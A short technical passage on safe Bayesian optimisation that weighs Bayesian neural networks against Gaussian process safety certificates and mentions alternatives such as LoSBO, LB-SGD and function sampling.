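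*Bayesian neural networks* are more flexible. They use a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures uncertainty. Xu and colleagues included two such models in their comparison, one that approximates the distribution around a single set of weights and one that draws samples from it. These searches had no safety constraints, so they don't show whether the networks' uncertainty is reliable enough to certify a trial as safe.

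Checking it by sampling would take a lot of computation. A search of 100 trials needs about 99.99 per cent safety per trial. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the program would have to draw about 30,000 independent networks, all predicting a safe result at the chosen setting. This would still measure the risk only under the network's own prior, and engineers probably find it harder to judge a prior over thousands of weights than a length scale.

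Some alternatives to the Gaussian process certificate have been tested with every trial required to be safe. They include the slope limits in LoSBO and LB-SGD and the function sampling of Tokmak and colleagues. Function sampling could also draw its functions from a Bayesian neural network, but they tested function sampling with at most two parameters.
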